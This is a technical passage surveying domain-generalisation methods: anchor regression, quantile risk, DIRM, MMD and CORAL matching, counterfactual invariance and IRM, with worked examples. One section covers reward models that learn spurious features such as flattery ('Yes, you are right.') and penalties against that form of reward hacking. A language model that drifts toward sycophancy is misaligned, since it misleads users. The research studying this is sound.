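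minimise over b: E[((Y − b·X) − P_A(Y − b·X))²] + γ E[(P_A(Y − b·X))²].

The two parts of the error are uncorrelated, so their mean squares add up to the total mean squared error. The objective is therefore

E[(Y − b·X)²] + (γ − 1) E[(P_A(Y − b·X))²],

which is least squares with a penalty of weight λ = γ − 1. At γ = 1 it is ordinary least squares. At γ = 0 it ignores all variation that the anchor explains. As γ grows without limit it uses only that variation, like the instrumental-variables method that economists use to estimate causal effects. To compute the solution, one multiplies the part of X and Y that A explains by √γ and runs ordinary least squares on the result.

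Rothenhäusler and colleagues prove that this objective equals a worst-case risk. They assume that X, Y and any hidden variables H solve a system of linear equations with noise ε, and that the anchor shifts these equations by MA, where the matrix M contains its direct effects. The noise has mean zero and is independent of A. Because the system is linear, the prediction error in training is

Y − b·X = w·(ε + MA),

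where the vector w depends on b and on the coefficients of the system. The part that A predicts is w·MA, and the rest is w·ε. In a new domain, an intervention replaces MA with a shift v, so the error becomes w·(ε + v) and the risk is

E[(w·ε)²] + (w·v)².

The ambiguity set contains every v that satisfies (u·v)² ≤ γ E[(u·MA)²] in every direction u. Taking u = w shows that (w·v)² is at most γ E[(w·MA)²], and by the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality some permitted v reaches this limit. The worst-case risk is therefore

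E[(w·ε)²] + γ E[(w·MA)²],

which is the objective of anchor regression. So γ states how large future shifts may be, in squared size, relative to those in training. The set excludes shifts in directions in which the anchor had no effect.

Their first example has an anchor A that is 1 or −1 with equal probability and a hidden variable H. The input X is A + H plus noise, and Y is X + 2H plus noise, where H and both noise terms have variance 1. The causal coefficient of X is 1, but H affects both X and Y, which raises the least-squares coefficient to 1.67. Setting the derivative of the objective to zero gives b = (4 + γ)/(2 + γ). The table shows the mean squared error when an intervention replaces A with a fixed shift t.

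| γ | b | t = 0 | t = 1.8 | t = 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 | 3.00 | 6.24 | 28.0 |
| 1 (least squares) | 1.67 | 3.22 | 4.66 | 14.3 |
| 5 | 1.29 | 4.02 | 4.28 | 6.06 |
| No limit (causal) | 1 | 5.00 | 5.00 | 5.00 |

With γ = 5, the rule has the smallest possible worst-case error over shifts of up to √5, or about 2.24. The causal rule does better only when the shift exceeds about 3.5. A user who expects moderate shifts but chooses the causal rule therefore accepts a larger error in exchange for protection against very large shifts.

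The anchor may also act directly on Y or on hidden variables, which the assumptions of instrumental-variables methods rule out. The guarantee then covers shifts in those variables too. In another example, where the hidden variable shifts, the direct causal effect of X predicts worse than both least squares and anchor regression with γ = 5, whatever the size of the shift. Causal coefficients minimise the worst-case error under changes in the inputs, but not necessarily under changes elsewhere in the system.

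In the linear example, anchor regression reduces to pooled least squares at every γ. All variables have mean zero in both domains, so every linear rule has a mean error of zero in each, and the penalty vanishes. The theorem also does not apply, because it assumes that the noise is independent of the anchor, and here the noise variance differs between domains.

### Replacing the worst case with a quantile

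For Gaussian data, Rothenhäusler and colleagues also interpret anchor regression as minimising a quantile of the mean squared error over values of the anchor. The squared shift (w·MA)² equals its average times the square of a standard Gaussian variable. That square is below 3.84 with probability 95%, so anchor regression with γ = 3.84 minimises the 95th percentile of this error.

Eastwood, Robey and colleagues (2022), in *Probable Domain Generalization via Quantile Risk Minimization*, make a quantile the training objective for predictors in general. *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025) motivates this by noting that no predictor can generalise to arbitrary domains. If domains are random draws from a distribution Q, the learner can instead ask for a low risk in most of them:

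minimise over f and t: t, subject to P(R_e(f) ≤ t) ≥ α, with e drawn from Q.

Suppose one predictor has a risk of 0.1 in 95% of domains and 0.9 in the rest, while another has a risk of 0.3 everywhere. The first is better at α = 0.9, where its bound t is 0.1 against 0.3, but worse at α = 0.99, where its bound is 0.9. The parameter α is easier to interpret than a penalty weight because it is the share of domains in which the user wants the bound to hold.

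The risks in a few training domains, say four, give little information about the worst 5% of domains, so the learner has to assume something about the distribution of risks to estimate a high quantile. If that distribution is Gaussian, the α-quantile is the mean plus a fixed number of standard deviations (1.645 at α = 0.95), which has the same form as the RVP objective. On Colored MNIST, the shape classifier would then have a lower risk quantile than the colour classifier only for α above about 0.977. The colour classifier's 90% error in the test domain is 15 standard deviations above its training mean, so the test domain is not a plausible draw from the assumed distribution.

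### Hidden common causes

REx's theorems assume that the inputs include every cause of Y. Bellot and van der Schaar (2020), in *Accounting for Unobserved Confounding in Domain Generalization*, study what happens when a hidden variable affects both the inputs and Y. The risk of the causal predictor may then differ between domains, and the predictor no longer minimises the risk in any of them. They show that, under an additive model in which only the noise behind the inputs changes between domains, the derivatives of its risk are still equal across domains. Their method, derivative invariant risk minimisation (DIRM), therefore solves

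minimise over f: average of R_e(f) + λ · Var(∇_β R_e(f)),

where β contains the weights of the final layer and the variance is taken across domains.

The first anchor-regression example illustrates the idea, with A = 1 and A = −1 as the two domains. At the causal coefficient b = 1, the prediction error is 2H plus noise, and the average product of X and this error is 2 in both domains. The derivative of the risk with respect to b is therefore −4 in both. A method requiring a derivative of zero would reject the causal coefficient, while DIRM accepts it. If the model also has an intercept, the derivative with respect to it is −2 times the mean error, which is equal in the two domains only at b = 1. Penalising only the variance of that derivative would reproduce the anchor penalty up to a constant factor. DIRM also includes the derivatives for the other weights in its penalty and extends the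 idea to nonlinear features.

Bellot and van der Schaar also connect their penalty to MM-REx. If each domain weight may fall to −η, the worst-case risk is at most the average risk plus two terms, each multiplied by 1 + mη. One term measures how much the derivatives differ between domains, and the other measures how much the average of Y² differs, which no predictor can change. The derivative term takes the largest difference over all permitted final-layer weights, but DIRM penalises the difference only at the current weights, so a small penalty in training does not ensure a small bound.

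DIRM does not solve the linear example. The derivatives for s = 10 and s = 20 are equal only when the weight on X1 is 0 and the weight on X2 is 1, so a large λ again leads to "predict X2". The noise in Y changes between these domains, which the additive model does not allow.

Bellot and van der Schaar simulate data with a hidden variable and true coefficients of 0 and 1. They report estimates of 0.91 and −1.02 for ERM, 0.14 and 0.62 for V-REx, and 0.01 and 0.95 for equal derivatives. But the equations they print for the simulation make Y equal to 0 whenever the hidden variable is active, so the estimates cannot have come from those equations.

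Their medical experiments do not depend on that simulation. The pneumonia task resembles Colored MNIST, with the hospital in place of colour. In the two training sets, 90% and 80% of the X-rays with pneumonia came from one institution, but only 10% did in the test set. The second task was to detect Parkinson's disease from voice recordings. The third was to predict survival after heart failure in a new medical study, and for this they removed patients' age from the data to create a hidden common cause.

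| Test accuracy | Pneumonia | Parkinson's disease | Survival |
|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 52.7% | 62.8% | 75.4% |
| Group DRO | 53.0% | 69.9% | 75.2% |
| V-REx | 57.7% | 72.5% | 75.1% |
| DIRM | 63.1% | 72.4% | 77.6% |

Random guessing would score about 50% on each task. DIRM beats V-REx by 5.4 points on pneumonia, where its standard deviation is 3 points, but does not beat it on Parkinson's disease. On survival, the task with a deliberately hidden cause, DIRM beats V-REx by 2.5 points, with standard deviations of about 1 point.

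## Equal feature distributions across domains

V-REx and anchor regression compare a model's errors across domains. Another family of penalties compares its features, the numbers that a network computes from an input before its final layer. Write g for the part of the network that computes the features and h for the classifier on top, so that f(X) = h(g(X)). If g(X) has the same distribution in every domain, g is an invariant representation. Training minimises

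average of R_e(f) + λ · sum over pairs of domains of D(i, j),

where D(i, j) measures how much the distribution of g(X) differs between domains i and j. Computing D needs no class labels, so in domain adaptation the unlabelled target inputs can serve as one of the domains. In domain generalisation the learner can only match the training domains to each other and hope that a new domain resembles them.

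An invariant predictor uses one classifier h that is optimal in every domain. This condition neither implies equal feature distributions nor follows from them. In the linear example, the best prediction of Y from X1 is X1 in both training domains, but X1 is not an invariant representation because its variance doubles from one domain to the other. The sign of X1 is an invariant representation because it is positive half of the time in both domains, but the best prediction of Y from that sign is ±2.5 in one domain and ±3.6 in the other.

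### Three matching penalties

Maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) is the largest gap between the averages of a function under two distributions, where the function ranges over a class that a kernel k defines. A kernel is a measure of similarity, such as the Gaussian kernel exp(−‖u − v‖²/2σ²). If u and u′ are independent draws of the features from one domain, and v and v′ from the other, then

MMD² = E[k(u, u′)] + E[k(v, v′)] − 2 E[k(u, v)].

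With a Gaussian kernel, MMD is zero only when the two distributions are identical. Training estimates the three averages from each small batch of examples.

CORAL (correlation alignment) compares only the covariance matrices C_i and C_j of the features. Its penalty is the sum of the squared differences between their entries, ‖C_i − C_j‖²_F, usually divided by a constant. For features with mean zero, this sum equals MMD² with the kernel (u·v)². CORAL takes little computation but does not detect differences between domains that leave the covariances equal. For example, suppose a single feature is −1 or 1 with equal probability in one domain, and −2, 0 or 2 with probabilities 1/8, 3/4 and 1/8 in the other. Both distributions have mean 0 and variance 1, so the CORAL penalty is zero, while MMD² with a Gaussian kernel of width σ = 1 is 0.148.

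Both penalties depend on the scale of the features. Dividing every feature by 10 and multiplying the final layer's weights by 10 leaves all predictions unchanged but cuts the CORAL penalty by a factor of 10,000. The penalty can therefore be small even when the distributions differ.

Domain-adversarial networks replace the fixed formula with a second network, the discriminator, which learns to guess from g(X) which domain an input came from. The objective is

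minimise over g and h, maximise over the discriminator: label loss − λ · domain loss.

Ganin and Lempitsky's *Unsupervised Domain Adaptation by Backpropagation* (2014) reduces this to ordinary training with a gradient reversal layer between g and the discriminator. The layer leaves the features unchanged in the forward pass and multiplies the gradient by −λ in the backward pass. Each step changes the discriminator to lower the domain loss and changes g to raise it. *Domain-Adversarial Training of Neural Networks* (2015) describes the end point of training as a saddle point, where no small change to g alone or to the discriminator alone improves that network's objective.

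With equal amounts of data from two domains, the best possible discriminator has a domain loss of 1 − JS bits, where JS is the Jensen–Shannon divergence between the two feature distributions. JS ranges from 0 when the distributions are identical to 1 when they do not overlap. With an ideal discriminator, the method therefore applies a penalty of λ · JS, but a weak discriminator can miss differences between the distributions.

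"Adversarial" means something different here than in adversarial training. The adversary predicts the domain and does not alter inputs, so nothing in the objective protects against small, deliberate changes to them.

### The bound that motivates matching

In 2007 Ben-David and colleagues proved a bound on the target error that became the main argument for matching. Zhao, Tachet des Combes and colleagues (2019), in *On Learning Invariant Representation for Domain Adaptation*, restate it for two labels and a class H of classifiers. Let Δ be the largest difference, over all pairs h and h′ in H, between how often the two classifiers disagree in the source domain S and in the target domain T. Let J be the smallest value of R_S + R_T that any single classifier in H achieves. Then, apart from sampling error,

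R_T(h) ≤ R_S(h) + Δ + J.

The proof uses the classifier h* that achieves J. Wherever h is wrong on the target, either h* is also wrong or the two disagree, so R_T(h) is at most R_T(h*) plus their rate of disagreement on the target. That rate exceeds their rate of disagreement on the source by at most Δ. On the source, they can disagree only where at least one of them is wrong, so their rate of disagreement there is at most R_S(h) + R_S(h*). The usual statement of the bound replaces Δ with half of a divergence that equals 2Δ.

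Training lowers R_S and matching lowers Δ, but neither controls J, which depends on the features when the classifier takes them as input. In an example from Zhao and colleagues, source inputs are uniform between −1 and 0, with label 1 above −½, and target inputs are uniform between 1 and 2, with label 1 below 1½. The rule "label 1 between −½ and 1½" is right in both domains, so J is zero on the raw inputs. If g adds 1 to negative inputs and subtracts 1 from positive ones, the features are uniform between 0 and 1 in both domains. They match perfectly, but label 1 occupies the upper half in the source and the lower half in the target. At each point, every classifier on these features is wrong in exactly one domain, so its source and target errors add up to 1, and a classifier with no source error gets every target input wrong.

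The original problem was a covariate shift that one simple rule could handle, and the matching itself created the conflict between the labels.

### When label frequencies differ

Perfect matching also forces errors whenever a label is more common in one domain than in another. Suppose 50% of the scans in hospital A show a disease, against 10% in hospital B. If the features have the same distribution in both hospitals, any classifier built on them flags the same share q of scans in both. Its error rate is at least |0.5 − q| in A and at least |q − 0.1| in B, so the two add up to at least 0.4. A classifier that makes no errors in A therefore flags half the scans in B and misclassifies at least 40% of all scans there. Without matching, a classifier could make no errors in either hospital if the scans were informative enough.

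Zhao and colleagues prove a bound that also covers imperfect matching. Let d be the square root of the Jensen–Shannon divergence. If the labels differ between the domains by at least as much as the features do,

R_S + R_T ≥ ½ (d(labels) − d(features))².

For the two hospitals with perfectly matched features, the bound is only 0.073. The counting argument gives the stronger figure of 0.4 but applies only when the features match exactly. *Domain Adaptation with Conditional Distribution Matching and Generalized Label Shift* (2020) concludes that methods which match features and minimise source error are "fundamentally flawed" when label distributions differ.

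Zhao and colleagues also trained domain-adversarial networks to transfer between three collections of digit images with different label frequencies. In all four tasks, target accuracy rose within ten iterations and then declined slowly while source training accuracy kept rising. *A Survey of Unsupervised Deep Domain Adaptation* (2018) notes that the decline was more apparent when the label frequencies differed more. This supports the explanation, although the theorem covers two labels and the digits have ten. The survey describes the question of when label frequencies can be aligned without target labels as an open problem. In domain generalisation, all the training domains have labels, so a user can reweight the examples to equalise the label frequencies before matching features, though the frequencies in the new domain may still differ.

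### Matching within each class

A common fix is to match the features separately for each label, so that P(g(X)|Y) is the same in every domain. Different label frequencies then no longer force errors. In the hospital example, a feature that perfectly separates diseased from healthy scans satisfies this condition in both hospitals. The condition also rules out Zhao and colleagues' harmful g, which maps label 1 to a different half of the interval in each domain.

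But the best classifier can still change with the label frequencies. Suppose a feature value is four times as common among diseased scans as among healthy ones in both hospitals. A scan with that value has an 80% chance of showing the disease in hospital A and about 31% in hospital B, so the best guess is "diseased" in A and "healthy" in B.

The two running examples show further differences between the conditions. The table compares only the training domains, assuming the two Colored MNIST labels are equally common.

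| Feature | Same distribution | Same distribution given Y | Same best prediction of Y |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shape (Colored MNIST) | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Colour (Colored MNIST) | Yes | No | No |
| X1 (linear example) | No | No | Yes |
| X2 (linear example) | No | Yes | No |

On Colored MNIST, half the images in each training domain are red, so a representation that encodes only colour has the same distribution in both domains. Matching distributions without labels does not penalise this representation, and the network can ignore shape without losing training accuracy, as it can under ERM. Matching within each class penalises colour, because 80% of the images with label 1 are red in one domain and 90% in the other. It does not penalise shape, so it selects the right feature.

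Both kinds of matching fail in the linear example. A feature u₁X1 + u₂X2 has variance s[(u₁ + u₂)² + u₂²] + u₂², which grows with s unless both weights are zero. Exact matching therefore leaves only a constant, and the model predicts 0, with mean squared errors of 20 and 40. Given Y, X2 is Y plus noise of variance 1 in every domain, while X1 has mean Y/2 and variance s/2. Matching given Y therefore discards the cause, X1, and keeps the spurious effect, X2, as V-REx did with a large λ. Matching within classes keeps a cause only if the cause's own distribution stays fixed across domains, as it does for the shapes of the digits.

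### Invariances shared by some of the domains

Each additional domain constrains the features further, leaving fewer representations to choose from. *Learning Subset-Shared Invariances for Domain Generalization with Mixture-of-Experts* (Nguyen, Tran and colleagues, 2026) proves that if the features match exactly within classes, the maximum information they can carry about the label never increases when a domain is added. This alone is no objection to matching, because the lost information may be spurious. Matching does harm when it removes a feature that is reliable in some domains, perhaps including the new one, but varies in others.

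Their experiment used a rotated version of Colored MNIST. They fixed the test domain and the total amount of training data, then divided the data among more and more domains. CORAL's accuracy rose and then fell, ending 2.58 points below its peak with a penalty weight of 1 and 7.91 points below with a weight of 500. The larger fall at the higher weight suggests that the penalty contributed to it. However, the theorem concerns matching within classes, while CORAL matches covariances without regard to labels.

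Nguyen and colleagues' method uses a mixture of experts, a network with several sub-networks and a router that sets how much each contributes for each input. If the router sends an expert examples of a class from several domains, the method matches the expert's features for that class across those domains only. It measures the difference between the domains' feature distributions with a smoothed transport distance. Nguyen and colleagues compared versions of the same architecture on PACS.

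| Matching within classes | Accuracy on PACS |
|---|---|
| None | 89.1% |
| All domains | 87.1% |
| Randomly chosen pairs of domains | 87.0% |
| Pairs chosen by the router | 89.0% |
| Pairs chosen by the router, with penalties that keep routing decisive and balanced | 90.9% |

Matching all domains lowered accuracy by two points. Letting the router choose what to match removed that loss but gave no gain until the extra routing penalties were added, so selective matching alone does not explain the 1.8-point improvement. The full method took about twelve times as long to train as ERM on a ResNet-50. Replacing the transport distance with MMD reduced this to about four times, but accuracy was then 89.3%, hardly better than with no matching.

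### How causal structure decides what to match

The choice between matching overall and matching within classes need not be a guess. Veitch, D'Amour and colleagues (2021), in *Counterfactual Invariance to Spurious Correlations*, derive it from how the data arise. Their starting point is a recorded attribute Z that should not affect the prediction, such as the sentiment of a product review when the task is to predict how many readers found it helpful. Write X(z) for the input that would have occurred if Z had been z and all else had stayed the same. A predictor is counterfactually invariant if

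f(X(z)) = f(X(z′)) for all z and z′.

A learner cannot check counterfactual invariance directly, because nobody observes the same review written in both moods. Veitch and colleagues prove that this invariance implies an independence that a learner can test on ordinary data, and that which independence to test depends on the causal structure.

| Causal structure | What counterfactual invariance implies |
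|---|---|
| Y causes X, as when a film's star rating shapes the review's text | f(X) is independent of Z given Y |
| X causes Y, and a hidden common cause links Y and Z | f(X) is independent of Z |
| X causes Y, and both Y and Z affect which examples enter the data | f(X) is independent of Z given Y |

The last row also requires a purely spurious association, meaning that once Z and the part of X that Z does not affect are known, the rest of X gives no further information about Y.

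The helpfulness task shows how the wrong choice does damage. Suppose clear reviews and book reviews both get more votes, and book reviews also tend to be positive. Clarity is unrelated to sentiment overall. Among reviews with many votes, however, an unclear one is more likely to be about a book and therefore positive, so clarity and sentiment are related once Y is fixed. A penalty within classes would therefore discourage a model from using clarity, which it should use.

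The penalty is the MMD between the distributions of f(X) for different values of Z, either overall or within each label. All values of Z occur within a single training domain, so Z is not a domain label and the method needs only one domain. The penalty encourages independence between f(X) and Z. This independence is necessary for counterfactual invariance but not sufficient, because it constrains the distributions of predictions and not the prediction for each input.

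Veitch and colleagues also give a guarantee for new domains that keep the causal relations and label frequencies but change the association between Y and Z. Under their conditions, the counterfactually invariant predictor with the lowest training risk also has the lowest risk of all such predictors in the new domain. If the association is purely spurious and no value of Z determines the label, it also has the lowest worst-case risk of all predictors. If Z also affects a part of the text that influences Y, an invariant predictor loses useful information. The theory does not cover the linear example because the distribution of Y changes there.

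Their experiments fine-tuned BERT. In one, they marked the words "the" and "a" in clothing reviews with a suffix that depended on a random Z, and made Z agree with the review score only 30% of the time. Because the score shapes the text, the penalty should, in theory, be applied within classes. With that penalty, switching the suffix changed 1.4% of predicted labels. With the overall penalty, the lowest rate was 2.8%, and strong versions of that penalty reduced accuracy.

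One test swapped positive and negative adjectives in natural reviews. The penalty that matched the causal structure made predictions less sensitive to the swap, while in one task the wrong penalty made them more sensitive than no penalty did. The matching penalty also gave the best accuracy when the association between sentiment and label changed, but lost some accuracy on data like the training set. In MultiNLI, where annotators wrote sentences to fit a given label, the penalty applied within classes raised worst-group accuracy, but the overall penalty did not. When the penalty weight was too large, the model gave every input the same label, which reduced worst-group accuracy to zero.

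### Penalising variation between views of one object

Some datasets contain several examples of one object, such as photographs of the same person with and without glasses. Heinze-Deml and Meinshausen use such groups in *Conditional Variance Penalties and Domain Shift Robustness* (2017). They give each object an identifier ID and minimise

average loss + λ · average over groups of Var(f(X) | Y, ID).

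The conditional variance penalty acts only on variation within groups, such as photographs of the same person, and no one has to name the attribute that varies. Suppose a model outputs 2 and 0 for two photographs of one person, and −1 and −3 for two of another. The variance within each group is 1, and the variance between the group averages is 2.25. An ordinary norm penalty shrinks both. Halving all the outputs, for example, reduces the variances to 0.25 and 0.56 but leaves their ratio unchanged. Heinze-Deml and Meinshausen found that stronger conditional variance penalties lowered the ratio of within-group to between-group variance in their networks, while stronger norm penalties did not. They report relative improvements of 9% to 28.6%.

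Grouping can solve the linear example if the right groups exist. Suppose someone records each case twice, with the same X1 and Y but fresh noise in X2. The penalty on a₁X1 + a₂X2 is then λa₂², and the pooled solution puts a weight of 15/(16 + λ) on X2 and the rest on X1. A λ of 134 brings the weight on X2 down to 0.1. Unlike matching, the repeated measurements provide evidence about which variation is irrelevant to Y.

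### Matching penalties in reward models

A reward model scores a language model's responses, and further training then makes the language model more likely to produce high-scoring ones. The reward model learns from the same kind of preference pairs as DPO, so it can pick up spurious features such as length or flattery. *Beyond Reward Hacking* (Wang, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) adds an MMD penalty on the differences in reward between responses with different values of such a feature. For length, the method first sorts the responses into bins.

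To test this on flattery, they put the phrase "Yes, you are right." in front of 80% of the preferred responses and 20% of the rejected ones. After training a language model against each reward model, they sampled 50 responses to every test prompt. With an ordinary reward model, all 50 responses contained the phrase for 92.67% of prompts. An overall MMD penalty lowered this to 62.64%, and a penalty applied separately to preferred and rejected responses lowered it to 19.78%.

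Veitch and colleagues' theory explains the difference, because here the label determined which responses got the phrase. Preferred responses make up 80% of those with the phrase and 20% of those without it. Even a perfect reward model would therefore score the two sets differently, and the overall penalty would penalise it for doing so. Because the user in these prompts always suggests the correct answer, the test measures a habit of phrasing more than dishonesty.

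The separate penalty was not always better. On film reviews in which every positive example mentioned a particular concept, such as music, the ordinary reward model averaged 73.9% accuracy on reviews with the concept. The overall penalty raised this to 88.0%, but the separate penalty lowered it to about 58%. On restaurant reviews, both penalties raised accuracy above 94%.

Both versions require the user to name the spurious feature. Yang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Factored Causal Representation Learning for Robust Reward Modeling in RLHF*, try to avoid this with gradient reversal. They split the features into two parts and compute the reward from only one. An adversary is trained to predict people's preferences from the other part, and the reversed gradient removes from that part whatever helps the prediction. In a domain-adversarial network, the adversary predicts the domain instead.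 A further term requires the two parts together to preserve the original features.

They inserted a stock opening phrase into 80% of the preferred and 20% of the rejected training responses, and into 30% of both in the test data. Compared with training on clean data, their reward model's ranking accuracy on the test pairs fell by 1.7 points, against 11.4 for a standard reward model and 4.0 for one that only limits how much information the features carry. The opponent is unlikely to explain the smaller drop. Because the phrase predicts preferences in the training data, gradient reversal pushes it out of the part of the features that the reward does not use. The requirement to preserve the features then favours storing it in the part that the reward uses.

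## Predictors whose final classifier is optimal in every domain

In both training domains of the linear example, the best prediction of Y from X1 is X1 itself. V-REx and feature matching still reject X1, because the noise in Y and the variance of X1 double from one domain to the other. Invariant risk minimisation (IRM) allows both changes, because it requires only that a single classifier on top of the features be optimal in every training domain.

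### Invariant causal prediction

IRM builds on a method for finding causes. Peters, Bühlmann and Meinshausen (2015), in *Causal inference using invariant prediction*, consider domains that differ through interventions on any variables except Y. The user need not know which variables the interventions changed. If S is the set of direct causes of Y and the model is linear, then apart from a constant

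Y = γ·X_S + ε,

where X_S contains the inputs in S. The coefficients γ and the distribution of the noise ε are the same in every domain, and ε is independent of X_S. A set that omits a direct cause need not have this property.

Invariant causal prediction tests every subset of the inputs for this property and reports only the inputs that appear in every subset that passes. If the test wrongly rejects the set of true causes at most 5% of the time, the reported inputs are all true causes with probability at least 95%. In gene-knockout data, for example, the activity of the gene YMR321C varied more under knockouts of other genes than without them, so the empty set failed. Given the activity of a second gene, YPL273W, the difference was no longer significant, so the set containing only that gene passed. If the domains do not differ and the data are Gaussian, every subset passes, including the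 empty one, so the method reports no causes.

The number of subsets doubles with each additional input, so twenty inputs have about a million subsets. An MNIST image has 784 pixels. Arjovsky and colleagues add that single pixels are the wrong variables for a causal model, because causal relations hold between the objects in an image.

The method also fails on the linear example, which has only four subsets. With enough data, it rejects all of them. The errors of "predict X1" vary more in one domain than in the other, and the errors of "predict X2" are correlated with X2.

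### The IRM problem

IRM replaces the search over subsets with learned features, and requires less of them. As before, g computes the features and h is the classifier on top. Arjovsky and colleagues call the combined predictor h∘g invariant if h has the lowest possible risk on those features in every domain at once. For squared error and cross-entropy, this means that the average of Y for a given feature value is the same in all domains where that value occurs. The noise around the average may differ, so X1 qualifies in the linear example. IRM looks for the invariant predictor with the lowest training risk:

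minimise over g and h: Σ R_e(h∘g)

subject to: for every training domain e, no other classifier on g has a lower risk than h.

Low risk has to be part of the objective because some invariant predictors are useless. In the linear example, a constant feature also has the same optimal classifier in both domains, but that classifier always predicts 0.

Arjovsky and colleagues connect this to causation by specifying which new domains can occur. Interventions may change the inputs in any way, as long as the average of Y given its direct causes stays the same and the noise in Y stays within a finite range. They state that a predictor is invariant across all these domains exactly when it uses only the direct causes of Y, and that this predictor has the lowest worst-case risk. *Against All Likelihood* (2026) still makes this case with the linear example, where the only regression whose coefficients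 stay the same is the one that uses the cause of Y.

A causal predictor is the safer choice only if the mechanisms that produce the other inputs might change. *Partial Transportability for Domain Generalization* (Jalaldoust, Bellot and Bareinboim, 2025) constructs a case with ten binary causes of Y and an input Z that copies Y 90% of the time. A classifier that uses the ten causes has an error of 20% in both training domains and in the test domain. A classifier that outputs Z has errors of 3%, 5% and 4% in those domains. Z is an effect of Y, but the mechanism that produces it never changes, so discarding Z loses accuracy for no benefit.

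### From the constraint to a gradient penalty

Each constraint in the IRM problem contains a minimisation of its own, which makes the problem hard to solve with a neural network. Arjovsky and colleagues reach a practical version, IRMv1, in several steps. They begin by replacing the constraints with a penalty:

minimise over g and h: Σ [R_e(h∘g) + λ D(h, g, e)],

where D measures how far h is from optimal in domain e.

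For squared error and a linear classifier with weights w, the optimal weights in a domain have a formula,

w_e = E[g gᵀ]⁻¹ E[g Y],

so an obvious choice for D is the squared distance ‖w − w_e‖². The linear example shows why this is a poor measure. Let the features be X1 and c·X2, and fix w = (1, 0), so that the model predicts X1 whatever the value of c. At c = 0 the spurious feature is gone and the penalty should be smallest. But as c shrinks towards zero, the optimal classifier compensates with an ever larger weight on the second feature, and the distance grows without limit.

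Multiplying through by the matrix E[g gᵀ] removes the inverse. The result is the amount by which w violates the normal equations, the conditions that define a least-squares solution:

D = ‖E[g gᵀ] w − E[g Y]‖².

It is zero exactly when w is optimal, and it changes smoothly with c. The table gives both measures for the domain with s = 10.

| c | Squared distance to the optimal classifier | Violation of the normal equations |
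|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.1 | 83.5 | 1 |
| 1 | 1.65 | 100 |
| 10 | 0.83 | 10,000 |

Under the distance measure, a learner that starts at c = 1 can lower the penalty by increasing c, whereas under the other measure it does so by moving c towards zero.

The new measure can still be reduced without changing any predictions. For example, multiplying the features by 0.1 and the weights by 10 cuts the penalty by a factor of 100. Arjovsky and colleagues prevent this by fixing w and training only the features. In principle, this doesn't limit which predictors the model can represent, because any invertible change to the classifier can be made in the features instead. The fixed classifier can even be the number 1, which makes the feature the prediction itself.

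For linear predictors they prove that this number is enough to detect invariance. If v·X is the prediction and the risks are convex and differentiable, v is an invariant predictor for some choice of linear features if and only if

v·∇R_e(v) = 0 in every domain.

The left side is the derivative of the risk when one multiplies the whole prediction by a number w, evaluated at w = 1. The condition therefore says that no domain would gain from scaling all the predictions up or down. With squared error, this derivative is twice the violation of the normal equations, and it exists for other losses too. Its square is the IRMv1 penalty:

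minimise over f: Σ [R_e(f) + λ (∂R_e(w·f)/∂w at w = 1)²].

If the network has several outputs, w multiplies all of them. The objective is not convex, even for linear predictors, so the result can depend on where training starts.

### The penalty on the linear example

For the rule a₁X1 + a₂X2, the derivative in the domain with parameter s is

2s(a₁² + 2a₁a₂ + 2a₂² − a₁ − 2a₂) + 2a₂².

| Rule | Derivative at s = 10 | Derivative at s = 20 | Sum of squares |
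|---|---|---|---|
| 30/31 · X2 | +0.62 | −0.62 | 0.78 |
| Pooled least squares | +0.59 | −0.59 | 0.69 |
| Predict X2 | +2 | +2 | 8 |
| Predict X1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The coefficient 30/31 is the best for X2 alone on the pooled data. It is slightly too large for the first domain, where 20/21 would be best, and slightly too small for the second, where 40/41 would be. The two domains' derivatives cancel on the pooled data, so ERM leaves the rule unchanged. IRMv1 squares each domain's derivative before adding them, so they cannot cancel.

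Only two linear rules have zero penalty. The derivative is a linear function of s, so it can be zero at both s = 10 and s = 20 only if the bracket and a₂² are both zero. This requires a₂ = 0 and a₁ equal to 0 or 1. "Predict X1" has half the risk of always predicting 0, so it is the solution when λ is very large.

As λ grows, the weight on the spurious feature X2 shrinks slowly, because near this solution the smallest possible penalty grows only with the fourth power of that weight. The best linear rule gives X2 a weight of about 0.12 at λ = 10,000 and about 0.03 at λ = 1,000,000. At λ = 10,000, this rule's error with s = 10 and X2 held at 0 is almost exactly 10, the same as for "predict X1", but setting X2 to one million would shift its prediction by more than 100,000.

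Squaring a derivative estimated from a small batch of examples overestimates the penalty on average, because the average square of a noisy estimate is the true square plus the variance of the noise. In the linear example, this bias would favour the wrong feature. With batches of 100, the squared estimate for "predict X1" would average 4 in the first domain and 16 in the second, although the true values are zero. For 30/31 · X2, it would average only about 1.1 and 1.9. Arjovsky and colleagues avoid the bias by multiplying the derivatives from two separate batches drawn from the same domain. The noise in the two batches is independent, so the product is correct on average.

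### How many domains are enough

Two domains identify X1 in the linear example, but that does not settle how many domains IRM needs in general. Arjovsky and colleagues answer this for linear models. They assume that

Y = γ·Z1 + ε,

where the noise ε has mean zero and is independent of Z1. The learner does not observe Z1 directly. It sees d inputs X that are a linear mixture of Z1 and other variables Z2, which may be correlated with both Z1 and ε. Some linear map must recover Z1 from X. The data need not be Gaussian, and no causal graph is necessary.

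Suppose that linear features of rank r, meaning r independent combinations of the inputs, support an invariant predictor across the training domains. The theorem states that this predictor is invariant in all domains if there are more than

d − r + d/r

training domains in "linear general position". This condition excludes domains that are too similar. For every nonzero vector x, the vectors E[X Xᵀ]x − E[X ε], one for each domain, must span more than d − r dimensions. Two random halves of one dataset do not count as two domains, because they give the same vector. Given enough domains, almost every choice of the matrices E[X Xᵀ] satisfies the condition.

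The proof is by contradiction. If the learned predictor differs from the true rule γ·Z1, and x is the difference between their coefficients, the normal equations imply that the feature matrix maps each of the vectors above to zero. A matrix of rank r maps only a space of d − r dimensions to zero, but general position requires the vectors above to span more than d − r dimensions, so the predictor must be the true rule. A higher rank makes that space smaller, so fewer domains are needed to rule out a wrong predictor. With ten inputs, rank 1 needs 20 domains, rank 2 needs 14, rank 5 needs 8, and rank 10 needs only 2. At rank 10 the features keep all the information in the inputs, so the requirement is that the full regression gives the same coefficients in both domains.

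The theorem can require more domains than necessary. In the linear example, the feature X1 has rank 1 and there are two inputs, so the formula requires four domains, although two are enough. A requirement that grows with the size of the model would be impractical for a neural network.

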